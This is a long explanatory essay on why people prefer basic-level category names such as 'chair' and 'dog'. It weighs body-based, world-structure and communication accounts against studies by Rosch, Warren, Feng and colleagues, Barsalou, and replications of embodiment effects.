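# Basic-level categories, the human body and other minds: why people agree on "chair" and "dog"

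## The middle level of categories and the question of where it comes from

In the psychology of concepts, the basic level is the level of generality at which people prefer to name and recognise things. Nearly everyone who sees a picture of a wooden seat with four legs and a back calls it a chair. "Furniture" and "kitchen chair" would also be correct, but hardly anyone says either. Before the basic level had a name, the psychologist Roger Brown pointed out in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958) that the dog on the lawn is also a boxer, a quadruped, an animate being and, to its owner, Prince, yet adults who name it for a child choose among these words very uniformly. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues at Berkeley studied this pattern in a series of experiments.

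*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent, usually under one name. A taxonomy is a set of categories nested by inclusion: every kitchen chair is a chair, and every chair is a piece of furniture. In this example, chair is the basic level, furniture is the more general, superordinate level, and kitchen chair is the more specific, subordinate level. For dog, the superordinate category is animal and a subordinate category is collie. Real taxonomies often have more than three levels. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) lists collie, dog, mammal, animal and living thing, so "middle level" is only a loose description. The basic level is whichever level people prefer, and finding it takes an experiment.

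A feature here is any property a learner can register in a thing, such as a part, a colour, a use or a movement made with it. Comparing features gives a first idea of why one level of category might stand out. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list features for 90 names of things, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The corrected list for furniture in general had no features. Table, lamp and chair averaged seven each. Their subordinate categories, such as kitchen chair, averaged 7.8, so nearly everything a person can say about a kitchen chair is also true of chairs in general.

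### Marks of the basic level

The clearest sign of the basic level is that people use its names when they name objects freely. Rosch and colleagues gave students packets of colour pictures of objects from nine taxonomies (musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds) and asked them to write a name under each. Of the 1,618 names the students wrote, 1,595 were basic, 14 were subordinate and one was superordinate.

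Some packets held only one item of furniture, so "furniture" would have been enough to identify it. Others held two kinds of chair, which only subordinate names could tell apart. The students wrote "chair" in both cases. They knew the other words. In a separate check, students made no errors with the superordinate names, and for fruit and man-made things they matched 16 of 18 pairs of subordinates perfectly. Nor were they just choosing the most common word, because the superordinate was more frequent in print in nine of 15 comparisons. Writing "chair" seems to be a settled habit rather than a choice fitted to the occasion. However, no listener was waiting to pick out the right picture, and people might well be more specific if one were.

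Recognition follows the same pattern. In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. On average, they correctly confirmed a match in 535 milliseconds with a basic name, 591 with a superordinate name and 659 with a subordinate one. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognize an object at the basic level, for example as a chair. They speculated that people then infer that it is furniture, or look for further details to identify it as a kitchen chair. The pictures showed only man-made things and fruit. Some of the delay with subordinate names may come from their length, since they were often long phrases such as "cross-cutting hand saw".

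Young children also name things at this level. When 30 three-year-olds each named nine of the pictures, 269 of their 270 answers were basic names. Even when they were wrong, they stayed at this level, often calling grapes "blueberries" but never "fruit". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because children can only use the words they hear, and adults mostly offer them basic names. A sorting task partly avoids this problem. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures at a time and asked which two were the same kind of thing. When the pair belonged to one basic category, such as two cats, the children chose correctly 99% of the time, although they could give the right name only 65% of the time. When the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a car and a train, they chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with a third expected from guessing.

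The last mark of the basic level concerns which words a language has. American Sign Language appeared to have fewer fixed signs for concrete objects than English has words, so Rosch and colleagues could ask which levels lacked signs. Penny Boyes-Braem, a co-author and fluent signer, interviewed three deaf native signers and a hearing linguist about the same nine taxonomies. For fruit and man-made things, the paper reported a consistent sign for 90% of the basic terms, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. Four informants is a small group, and the researchers counted a sign as existing if any one of them thought it did. But they applied that generous rule at every level, so it does not obviously favour the basic one.

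### Trees, fish and birds

For living things, the basic level was more general than Rosch and colleagues had expected. They had expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had collected considerable evidence that the first plant names to enter a language refer to genera, such as oak and maple. For the Berkeley students, the basic level was instead tree, fish and bird, and the naming counts given above treat it as such. The feature lists show the same pattern and may explain it. The corrected lists had ten features for tree and an average of 11 for oak, maple and birch, so moving down a level added almost no features. The sign-language informants similarly had signs for tree, fish and bird, but for only 22% of the terms at the level of oak and trout.

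One explanation is that no real gap separates the categories at the lower level. A field guide to all the oaks and maples of North America shows that the two groups overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seed. Berlin replied that people in one region meet only a few varieties of each genus, and that among those few there is a real gap between oak and maple. English also has many single words for kinds of tree, fish and bird but far fewer for kinds of chair or hammer, which suggests that English speakers once made their main divisions at the lower level. Rosch and colleagues came to think that biological taxonomies probably have two possible basic levels, and that city dwellers know too little to use the lower one.

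Dogs fit this explanation. Mammals are at the same level of classification as birds and fish, but people say "dog" or "cow" and seldom "mammal". They know mammals better than birds or fish, and the names they prefer for mammals are one level more specific.

But ignorance cannot simply mean not knowing the words. The students confused oaks with maples and made errors with all the fish, but they told the cardinal, the eagle and the sparrow apart without a mistake, and their classmates still wrote "bird". If lack of knowledge is the cause, they lacked facts about eagles that don't apply equally to other birds. Either way, the basic level for the same trees and fish differed between Berlin's studies and Berkeley, so the trees and fish alone cannot explain the difference.

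### What agreement among people cannot settle

The concept of an affordance helps in asking whether the body is responsible. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) for what the environment offers an animal. More narrowly, an affordance is an action that an object or surface makes possible for a creature with a particular body. A surface that is level, flat, rigid and large enough affords support. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting, though knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Measuring the cube alone cannot reveal this, because the affordance depends on both the cube and the hand.

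Affordances alone do not sort things into basic categories. Gibson stressed that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and that a person can see all these uses without classifying the stone as anything. Similarly, people can sit on a ledge, a stool, a bench or a couch, so the affordance of sitting picks out seats, a wider class than chairs. Deriving "chair" from the body requires the whole routine of approaching, turning, bending and leaning back, and probably the look of the object as well.

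All the participants in the experiments so far had similar bodies and lived among similar objects. Their hands were about the same size, their legs folded at about the same height, and they saw with human eyes. They may agree on "chair" because chairs form a natural cluster that any observer would find, or equally because creatures built like humans all interact with chairs in the same way. Testing more people would not settle which explanation is right, because they would have human bodies too. The sign-language study tested a different language, but its participants had the same kind of bodies and furniture. A comparison between cultures can vary the plants, tools and words, but all the participants still have human bodies.

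Furniture makes the question harder because people design it for themselves. Gibson observed that humans have reshaped their surroundings to change what those surroundings offer them, and that a stair suits the length of a person's legs. A chair's seat is at knee height for the same reason. Someone who measured a thousand chairs without thinking about sitting would find that seats, legs and backs occur together at certain sizes, and this pattern would partly and indirectly reflect the human body. Dogs and oaks raise this problem less, although breeders have shaped dogs.

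Rosch and her colleagues wanted to show that categories follow a structure "out there", but they said that this structure includes a knower. Given someone who can perceive feathers, fur and wings, it is a fact about the world that wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. Which features a creature can perceive depends on its species. A dog must perceive differences of smell that humans miss, and since a dog has a different body, Rosch wrote, "its motor interactions with objects are necessarily differently structured". She thought the world of a bat, a frog or a bee would be more different still. None of the experiments tested how these differences would affect the basic level of a dog or a bee.

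By 1978 Rosch also doubted the features themselves. She had earlier thought of them as belonging to the real world, but when she reread what the students had written, she found that some made little sense on their own. Nobody would pick out a "seat" without already knowing about chairs. A piano is "large" for furniture but small beside a building. "You eat on it", said of a table, assumes there are people who eat meals. If people define features partly to suit the categories they already have, then a count of features cannot be an independent check on those categories.

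### Three accounts and their predictions

On the body account, the way human bodies perceive and handle things determines the basic level. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue forcefully for this view in *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), where they call the division between basic and other categories "body-based". For them, the basic level is the highest at which one mental image can stand for the whole category, the members have a similar overall shape, and a person uses similar movements on all of them. It is also the level at which most knowledge is organised. In a thought experiment about a different concept, they argue that stationary spheres floating in some medium, and perceiving equally in all directions, would have no notion of front or back. Applied to chairs, the same reasoning predicts that a creature whose body makes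 it see or handle things differently will prefer another level or draw different categories altogether, and that a mind with no body would have no reason of its own to prefer any level.

The same data have been used to support the opposite view. Lakoff (2012), in *Explaining Embodied Cognition Results*, credits Rosch with showing that basic categories are defined by three kinds of embodiment, namely the perception of whole shapes, mental imagery and programmes of movement. But in 1976 Rosch and colleagues presented these findings, including the movements people make with chairs and the overlap between outlines of chairs, as signs that basic categories mirror the structure of the environment. On this world-structure account, the way features cluster in the world fixes the basic level, whoever observes them. Later researchers made the account precise with category utility, a measure of how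 much knowing a thing's category improves guesses about its features. The account predicts that any learner able to register roughly the same features will arrive at the same level, even if it has a different body or none. That condition is demanding, because an animal that sorts things by smell, such as a dog, could follow the structure of the world faithfully and still not arrive at "chair".

Brown instead held that the most common name for a thing is at the "level of usual utility", the level at which a community needs to treat things as alike or different. People treat one spoon as interchangeable with another but different from a fork, so they say "spoon". He suggested that individual coins might acquire their own names if everyone became a coin collector. On the communication account, which generalises Brown's idea, what people know, need to say and hear others say determines the basic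 level. A mind without a body that learned from human talk should therefore adopt the human basic level. A community of creatures with other bodies should name things at whatever level its own dealings require, and a solitary mind with no such dealings would have no reason to prefer any level.

These predictions overlap more than their proponents suggest. Lakoff and Johnson allow that basic-level human categories match real divisions in the world quite accurately, and people in a community deal with chairs largely by sitting on them, which takes a body. So a match with human categories can be hard to interpret. If a program that had learned only from human writing preferred "chair" to "furniture", the communication account would predict this outright. The result would also be consistent with the world-structure account if the writing conveys enough of the features, and a defender of the body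 account could answer that the writers had bodies and passed the preference on. It would be much harder to explain, on the body or communication account, why a learner with no limbs and no exposure to human names for things still grouped them as chairs and dogs.

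## The body account: shared movements and human-sized objects

Anyone who recognises a chair also knows how to sit in one. Defenders of the body account think this knowledge is part of what makes chairs a category. Lakoff, who taught at Berkeley while Rosch worked there, made this case in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987). *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models* (Evans and Green, 2006) describes the book as an attempt to model language in a way that fits psychological findings like Rosch's. Lakoff called the properties that mark out basic categories "interactional", meaning that they arise when people with a certain kind of body deal with objects, and do not belong to the objects alone. Affordances, such as being good to sit on, are properties of this kind.

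Lakoff and Johnson explain the idea through colour in *The Embodied Mind*. The red of blood depends on the light and the surface, but also on the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the human retina and the nerve circuits behind them. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same red. They conclude that colour is neither in the blood itself nor made up by the observer. They think much the same of "chair" and "car", because the basic level is where human ways of seeing, imagining and moving work best on the things around us. People easily tell elephants from giraffes but struggle to tell one species of elephant from another. Lakoff and Johnson suggest this is partly because evolution never required the same accuracy above or below the basic level.

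The strongest version of the argument accepts that the world has structure. Chairs form a tight group because they share many features, but many of those features involve a human body. They include the movements of sitting, which only creatures with a suitable body can make, and two items from the students' list for "chair", "comfortable" and "holds people". For a creature without such a body, the sharp rise in shared features from "furniture" to "chair" could shrink or move to another level.

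Lakoff and Johnson have more trouble explaining why the same level is basic for images, shapes and movements. The best answer they know comes from the psychologists Tversky and Hemenway (1984), who argue that all three depend on how an object's parts fit together. Parts belong to the object, so accepting this answer means conceding a good deal to the world-structure account.

### Counting movements

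Rosch and colleagues had already tested the claim about movement. They divided the 90 names used for the feature lists into ten sets of nine and collected usable descriptions from 200 psychology students, 20 for each set. An experimenter first mimed riding a bicycle and had the students practise naming the movements of different parts of the body. The students then had three minutes per name to describe, in as much detail as they could, the muscle movements they make when they use or interact with the object.

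The researchers first separated each description into activities, such as sitting down on a chair or picking it up to carry it. Within an activity, students' descriptions matched only if they mentioned the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence. For example, bending the knees between turning one's back to the chair and putting weight on it was a different movement from bending them later to put one's feet up on a desk. The researchers counted a movement for a name if at least four of the 20 students mentioned it. Three people independently coded a random sample of nine descriptions and agreed at least 88% of the time.

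For fruit and man-made things, the number of shared movements rose steeply from the superordinate to the basic level and then levelled off:

| Taxonomy | Superordinate name | Basic names (average) | Subordinate names (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
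| Vehicles | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

The only movement listed for furniture was scanning it with the eyes. For chairs, the students described turning the head and body, placing the feet, bending the knees and waist, reaching out to touch the chair, releasing their weight and leaning back. The lists for more specific names differed little from this one. The list for kitchen chairs left out the turn of the head, and the list for living room chairs added a sinking of the body. Rosch and colleagues found no significant difference between the basic and subordinate tallies. They attributed most of the small changes to chance, since a movement could just reach or just miss the four students needed for it to be listed.

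Living things showed no such rise. The students shared eight movements for "tree" but averaged six for maple, birch and oak. They shared 17 for "fish" and averaged 13 for bass, trout and salmon. "Bird" had seven, and the three kinds of bird averaged 7.3. This fits the other evidence that tree, fish and bird were already basic for these students. However, the sets did not include "plant" or "animal", so nobody knows whether shared movements would rise from "animal" to "bird".

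Birds pose another problem for the body account. The students interacted with a bird by looking at it. They scanned, followed it with their eyes, squinted and tipped their heads back. Rosch and colleagues noted that looking at a bird and looking at a tree produced quite different lists, so these movements do carry some information. Even so, seven movements of the eyes, head and neck are a weak basis for a category that the students used as readily as "chair". People hardly handle birds, so a defender of the body account would have to rely on how people see them.

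People in the experiment may have described their own movements inaccurately from memory, so Rosch and colleagues checked the lists with a class of 28 students. Four students who did not know the purpose each performed one action: sitting down on a chair, eating a small bunch of grapes, putting on a sock or hammering a nail. The rest of the class wrote down what they saw, and the researchers analysed 20 of these descriptions. For three of the four actions, the observers recorded every movement on the imagined list. They also added an average of 2.7 movements to lists that averaged 19, all finer details or extensions of movements already there. This is good evidence that the lists for chairs and hammers were accurate. But all four actions used basic-level objects, so the check did not test the lists for broader categories such as "furniture".

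### Whether movement explains the level

That gap matters because the main result is the low tallies for superordinates. The students worked from names, and nobody can picture using furniture in general. Rosch and colleagues also counted every movement the students mentioned, shared or not, and found significantly fewer for superordinate names. If each student had simply imagined a different piece of furniture, they would have agreed less but written as much as they did for chairs. So the low score is probably due in part to students having little to imagine when given the word "furniture".

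People have no routine for using furniture in general, because they lie on beds, switch on lamps and eat at tables. Any category that includes all of these will almost inevitably score low on shared movements, whatever led people to form it. Lakoff and Johnson take the lack of a routine as evidence for their view. The experiment describes this difference between furniture and chairs very well, but it doesn't show that the difference is why people prefer "chair".

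We cannot tell from the experiment whether people rely on movements, features or shapes, because all three rise together. The flat line for movements below the basic level seems more informative, since someone who knows how to sit on a chair learns almost no new movements from being told that it is a kitchen chair. But the feature lists level off at the same point, and outlines of objects gain much less in similarity there than they do between the superordinate and basic levels. Rosch and colleagues did not try to settle whether physical features or sequences of action were more fundamental, and wrote that the question was not important for their purposes.

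To separate the effects of shape and movement, researchers would need objects that look alike but call for different movements, or objects that look different but call for the same ones. Rosch and colleagues thought English speakers might treat beanbag chairs as a basic category of their own, on a level with "chair". People do get into a beanbag differently, but it also has a different shape, with no legs or back, so even if the guess is right, movement may not be the reason.

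People may also think of a movement because they already have the category. A student who reads "chair" thinks of sitting because that is what chairs are for, and would probably not think of standing on one to change a light bulb, although the human body allows both. One participant was a former aircraft mechanic, whose movements differed between types of plane because he had worked on their engines. These movements came from his work, since his body was no different from those of the other students. An account based on movement therefore has to include people's habits as well as their bodies, which brings it close to the communication account.

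A historical version of the body account avoids some of these difficulties. In 1978 Rosch stressed that her principles concerned how categories form in a culture, and she did not intend them as a theory of how children acquire categories or how adults process them. Perhaps human bodies shaped the vocabulary over many generations, and each child simply learns the result. This position is reasonable but predicts less about individuals, since a person who had never been able to sit in a chair would still call it a chair.

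### Steps measured in leg lengths

Better evidence that the body divides up the world comes from research on affordances, where researchers can measure both the object and the person. In *Perceiving Affordances* (1984), the psychologist William Warren studied how people judge whether they can climb a stair. He expected their judgments to depend on the height of the step relative to the length of their legs. *Climbability*, a summary of this research, reports that people judge a step too high when it exceeds 88% of their leg length, defined as standing height minus sitting height.

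Suppose one person is 160 cm tall standing and 90 cm sitting, and another is 185 cm standing and 95 cm sitting, so their legs are 70 cm and 90 cm long. Multiplying leg length by 0.88 puts the first person's boundary at about 62 cm and the second person's at about 79 cm. A step 70 cm high has a ratio of 1.0 for the shorter person, who should judge it unclimbable, and 0.78 for the taller one, who should judge it climbable. A 62 cm step for the first person is equivalent to a 79 cm step for the second, although the second step is 17 cm higher. Psychologists call this kind of affordance body-scaled.

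Warren also derived the boundary from the mechanics of the leg, which gave him a reason, independent of people's judgments, to expect it where it was. He predicted people's preferred step height from measurements of the energy they used while climbing. Leg length alone is not always enough to predict the boundary, and later researchers added other variables to his analysis. Franchak and Adolph (2014) describe such a boundary, or "critical point", as the place where an action changes from possible to impossible, but warn that formal definitions vary greatly, which makes studies hard to compare.

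Step heights vary continuously, but each person has a limit that divides them into climbable and unclimbable. Warren suggested that such limits provide a natural basis for the categories people perceive, as the body account needs them to.

Still, the boundary depends on each person's body, while people with different bodies share the same words. The two people in the example disagree about whether they can climb a 70 cm step, but both would call it a step. A small child has to climb onto an ordinary dining chair, yet three-year-olds name chairs at the same level as adults do. If each person's body fixed their categories directly, children and adults, or short and tall people, ought to differ more than they do. A defender of the body account can answer that chairs suit a typical adult and that children see adults using them, but this answer no longer explains the child's categories by the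 child's own body.

### A divide near the size of a person

Gibson had written that a separate object must be comparable in size to an animal to afford that animal any behaviour. Feng, Xu and colleagues reasoned from this that everyday objects might divide into two kinds at about the size of the human body, and tested the idea in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* (2024). They showed pictures of objects to people in China, mostly students at Tsinghua University, and asked questions such as "Which objects are sit-able?" The analysis covered 528 people, 14 actions and 24 objects, from a few that fit in the hand to an airplane.

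For each object, the researchers calculated the percentage of people who said it afforded each action; a hammer, for example, scored 88% for grasping. This gave each object a profile of 14 numbers. The researchers measured how similar two profiles were using a correlation, which is 1 when they match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. They then sorted the objects into seven size bands by diagonal length and compared each band with the next.

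Neighbouring size bands mostly had similar profiles, with correlations above 0.45. The exception was the pair averaging 77 cm and 146 cm, where the correlation fell to about zero. People mostly grasped, held or threw the objects below this break, and sat or stood on those above it. The jump in size between these two bands was no greater than elsewhere, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

The break could have fallen near human size by coincidence. To test this, Feng and colleagues asked new groups to answer as if they were as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. They excluded people who imagined a height between 100 and 200 cm, which left 100 participants. The cat group imagined themselves 42 cm tall on average, and the break moved down by one size band. The elephant group imagined an average height of 450 cm, with enormous variation, and the break seemed to move up. But this upward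 shift was only a trend, since the two comparisons gave p-values of 0.099 and 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The researchers took this as evidence that body size causes the boundary. One of the three reviewers whose reports appeared with Feng and colleagues' paper rejected that conclusion, because different people took part in each condition and the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also told participants to answer on the basis of the imagined body, and anyone can work out that a cat-sized person couldn't lift a large object. The shift shows that people understand how affordances depend on size, but it leaves open whether they see or group objects differently.

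A test on language models makes this problem harder to ignore. Feng and colleagues asked the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT the same questions in words, in 20 separate conversations each. Neither model had a body, but both showed a dip in the same place as people, between the 77 cm and 146 cm bands, though it was shallower. A test of the dip's overall depth was significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) and narrowly missed significance for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two smaller and older models, BERT and GPT-2, had no reliable dip.

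The simplest explanation, as one reviewer pointed out, is that most descriptions of actions refer to typical human behaviour, so a model that learned from them could reproduce the divide without any bodily experience. Feng and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that the models learned a human point of view from their training text. The result shows that general knowledge is enough to answer this questionnaire. The human participants could have relied on it too, so their answers are weak evidence about the role of each person's own body.

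Feng and colleagues also scanned the brains of 12 people while they judged whether they could grasp, kick, lift or sit on four objects. For the bottle and the football, but not the bed and the piano, activity in two visual regions differed according to whether the action suited the object. The researchers concluded that only objects small enough to manipulate offer affordances, and that people treat larger things as part of the surroundings. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which people readily said that large objects afford sitting and standing. The scan covered so few people and objects that it is better treated as a pilot, as one of the reviewers said.

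The editors of *eLife*, which published the paper, called the findings valuable but the evidence "incomplete", meaning that the main claims are only partly supported. One reviewer objected that the study used too few objects to rule out other explanations, because size correlates with many other properties. The survey shows a quite clear break where the researchers predicted it, but the claim that this break comes from the body is much less secure.

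Even if that claim is right, the break is too coarse to locate a basic level. It separates hammers, kettles and phones from beds, pianos and airplanes, and both classes are broader than "tool" or "furniture". The experiment could hardly have found a finer division, because it used only one typical picture for each kind of object. To find a basic level, researchers would need to test several chairs and several tables, and check whether two chairs allow more similar actions than a chair and a table do.

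## Theories that concepts reuse perception and movement

Research on stairs and object sizes shows how bodies limit what people can do, but the body account also needs a link between actions and concepts. A well-known theory by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou seems to provide one. In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), he proposed that people think about chairs using the same brain systems they use to see chairs and sit on them.

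Barsalou was arguing against an assumption, common in cognitive science since the mid-twentieth century, that the mind translates sensory input into a separate internal code. Psychologists call such a code amodal because it belongs to no particular sense. An amodal concept of a chair might be a list with entries for seat, back and legs, and it would resemble a real chair no more than the word "chair" does. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how the brain makes this translation, or how amodal symbols connect to things in the world. He also found little direct evidence that such symbols exist, and complained that theories built on them could explain any result after the fact.

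### How a chair becomes a concept

In Barsalou's theory, when someone looks at a chair, groups of neurons respond to its edges, colours and position. Attention selects one aspect, such as the shape, and largely filters out the rest. The brain then stores a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol, though it is not a picture and the person need not be conscious of it. Some neurons respond to a line whatever its length or angle, so a record can leave out details that any drawing would have to include. Barsalou uses "perceptual" broadly to include the felt position of the limbs and inner states such as emotions, so sitting down can leave records of bending the knees and of relief at taking the weight off one's feet.

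These fragments form a structure that Barsalou calls a frame. His example is a car, but the same steps work for a chair. When a child first studies a wooden kitchen chair, the child's brain stores fragments for the seat, back and legs, and where each belongs in the overall shape. When the child later sees an armchair, they remember the kitchen chair and attend to the same regions. The padded seat is then stored as an alternative to the wooden seat, in the same place in the frame. Fragments from the same chair link to one another, so the child can recall that chair as a whole, while rival fragments for the same place inhibit each other. Links grow stronger with use. After the child has seen dozens of chairs, the frame holds a usual kind of seat and many alternatives.

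Thinking of a chair means reactivating part of this frame. Barsalou calls the result a simulation, a partial re-enactment of past perception and movement. Someone wondering whether a chair will fit under a desk might re-enact its height and outline, and someone with a sore back might re-enact leaning against it. The frame and the simulations it can produce make up a simulator, and for Barsalou the simulator is the concept. Two people may picture different chairs and still share the concept, because each could simulate what the other has in mind. A person understands "chair" well enough once they can simulate the chairs common in their culture and what people do with them.

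The simulator also has to do the jobs for which other theorists wanted amodal symbols. It lets a person recognise an object as a chair if it can produce a good enough simulation of the object. It can combine fragments in new ways, so a person can imagine a pitted lavender chair, or a dog that serves as a chair, without having seen either. It also supports practical reasoning. For example, a diner who wants to hide from someone entering a restaurant can simulate holding up a newspaper or a matchbook, and realise that only the newspaper would cover a face. Barsalou mainly wanted to show that a system built from perception could do all this, and he supported the theory mostly with theoretical arguments.

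### The by-product objection and the hub

Thinking about objects often activates sensory and motor areas of the brain. Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis and a New Proposal*, accept this but deny that it shows what concepts are made of. A concept could be abstract, and activity could spread from it to the motor system because the two are connected. Someone who reads the word "lemon" may salivate, but salivating is hardly part of knowing what a lemon is. Activity in the brain's hand area when someone thinks of a hammer might be a similar by-product.

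Mahon and Caramazza suggest that a concept has an abstract core, which sensory and motor information fills out each time the concept is used. On this view, a person who lost the motor information about hammers would understand hammers less well but would still have the concept.

The neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson and her colleagues proposed another intermediate position, the hub-and-spoke model. In this model, separate brain regions, the spokes, store how a chair looks, how it feels and how to sit on it, and a hub towards the front of the temporal lobes connects them. The hub belongs to no single sense, so it can represent a beanbag and a dining chair as similar despite their different shapes. The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages the region of the proposed hub. Patients lose knowledge of things whether researchers test them with words, pictures or sounds.

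Barsalou also allowed for regions that combine information from different sensory and motor areas, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio called convergence zones. But in Damasio's account, these zones contain only the instructions for reactivating records stored elsewhere. The disagreement with the hub model is therefore fairly narrow, and concerns whether the linking region itself holds knowledge about which things are alike.

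### Handles

If thinking about objects re-enacts movement, it should help or hinder other movements that people make at the same time. In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, Tucker and Ellis (1998) showed people photographs of graspable objects and asked them to decide quickly whether each was upright or upside down. Whether the handle was on the left or right was irrelevant to the answer. In one experiment, people answered by pressing a key with their left or right hand, and they tended to respond faster when the handle was on the same side as the hand they needed. Tucker and Ellis took their results to support the view that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the actions a person could perform with it.

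This handle-compatibility effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 participants and found an average effect of 0.106 standard deviations. If differences between people follow a bell curve, about 54 people in 100 respond faster when hand and handle match, compared with 50 if the handle made no difference. Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, give the average difference as 10 milliseconds.

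Grasping may not be the cause, because a handle sticks out to one side and people respond faster to almost anything on the same side as the response, a pattern psychologists call the Simon effect. Warman and colleagues describe a study with silhouettes of teapots in which people favoured the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle. Other researchers found similar effects when people answered with their left and right feet.

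Some results do favour the grasping explanation. In one experiment that Warman and colleagues discuss, the effect appeared when an object was in front of a clear screen but not when it was out of reach behind it. Ambrosecchia, Marino and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial stimulus-response compatibility and affordance effects are not ruled by the same mechanisms*, had people practise pressing the key on the opposite side from a stimulus before they responded to objects with handles. They concluded that the handle effect and the simple effect of position have different mechanisms.

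Warman and colleagues tried to control for position in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 68 people judged 20 household objects while an eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre. Responses took 623.1 milliseconds on average when the hand matched the handle and 622.9 when it did not. The data ruled out an effect as large as the meta-analytic average. In the second experiment, another 68 people looked at a point above or below the object. A match made them 13 milliseconds faster when they looked above the object, so that it fell in the lower half of their view, but made no reliable difference when they looked below it.

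People handle most things in the lower half of their view, so this result fits the idea that seeing an object prepares an action. Warman and colleagues did not claim to have proved this idea. They suggested that the first experiment might have failed because participants could not move their eyes. The effect may well be real in some conditions, but it does not look much like the automatic response to any graspable object that Tucker and Ellis described.

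### Sentences

The action-sentence compatibility effect extends the same idea to language. "Art handed you the pen" describes movement toward the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes movement away. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether such sentences made sense by moving a hand toward or away from the body. People responded faster when the direction of movement matched the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. In another, it was 170 milliseconds. Researchers often cited these results in support of embodied theories of language.

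Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large attempt to repeat the finding. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, analysed 1,278 people from 18 laboratories. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they released the key and moved to another key nearer to or farther from the body. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that an effect above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature and that one below 50 would be too small to matter. The 903 native English speakers took these average times to release the key:

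| Movement in the sentence | Answer toward the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Away from the body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

If the effect were present, people would answer faster toward the body after "toward" sentences and faster away from it after "away" sentences. Answers away from the body took one millisecond longer than answers toward it after both kinds of sentence. The full statistical analysis gave a standardised effect of 0.0036, and none of the laboratories, including the six that tested non-native speakers, found a reliable effect.

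Morey and colleagues pointed out that they tested only one version of the task, and that other experiments and brain studies also suggest a role for the motor system in language. That is fair, but their failed replication removes one of the best-known pieces of behavioural evidence. A successful replication would not have settled the argument with Mahon and Caramazza, because activity spreading from an abstract concept to the motor system could also speed up a matching movement. The result doesn't refute Barsalou either, since a simulation could be real but too faint to affect a key press.

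### What activity in the brain can show

Barsalou also relied on brain imaging, which finds that visual areas are highly active when people do conceptual tasks with animals, and that areas for movement and touch are highly active when the tasks involve tools. These scans don't show whether a person could have understood "hammer" without that activity. Timing helps a little, because activity that starts a second or two after the word probably reflects deliberate imagining. But early activity could still have spread from a concept stored elsewhere, since signals cross the brain in a fraction of a second.

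Brain damage provides a stronger test because it can reveal what happens when an area stops working. Barsalou cites research showing that damage to visual areas disrupted knowledge of things like birds, while damage to areas for movement and touch disrupted knowledge of tools. The by-product view predicts that damage to motor areas will leave most knowledge of tools intact. Some patients with apraxia fit this prediction, since they can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza consider the evidence from patients a serious problem for the strongest embodied theories.

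Evidence from patients is hard to interpret, whichever side cites it, because brain damage rarely affects only one area. A person who loses knowledge of tools may have lost tissue that links the senses as well as tissue that controls the hand. People born blind or without hands offer another test, because they never had some of the experiences that a simulation would re-enact. Caramazza and colleagues (2014) reviewed the behavioural and imaging research and noted that investigators disagreed about whether it supported embodied theories or was equally consistent with classical ones.

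The imaging results compare tools with animals, which are both superordinate categories, so they cannot explain why people prefer the basic-level word "hammer" to "tool". To explain that, researchers would need to compare levels within one category, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". Even then, more motor activity for "chair" than for "furniture" might only mean that "furniture" brings no particular movement to mind, which the students' lists of movements had already suggested.

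### Storage and boundaries

Discussions of embodiment often combine the claim that the brain stores concepts in sensory and motor form with the claim that the body determines the boundaries between categories such as chairs and tables. The body account of the basic level needs only the second claim.

Barsalou's theory is about how concepts are stored. He wrote that it "does not address how the cognitive system divides the world into categories", and he also left open why attention selects some features over others. A person could follow the steps he described to build a simulator for chairs, for kitchen chairs or perhaps for furniture. He did remark that simulators develop to track meaningful units in the world, which would suit the world-structure account, but his theory is equally compatible with the communication account. A child might store every concept as fragments of sight and movement,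 but put certain fragments together because adults call all those objects "chair". Other people would then have set the boundary of a concept that was still sensory and motor in form.

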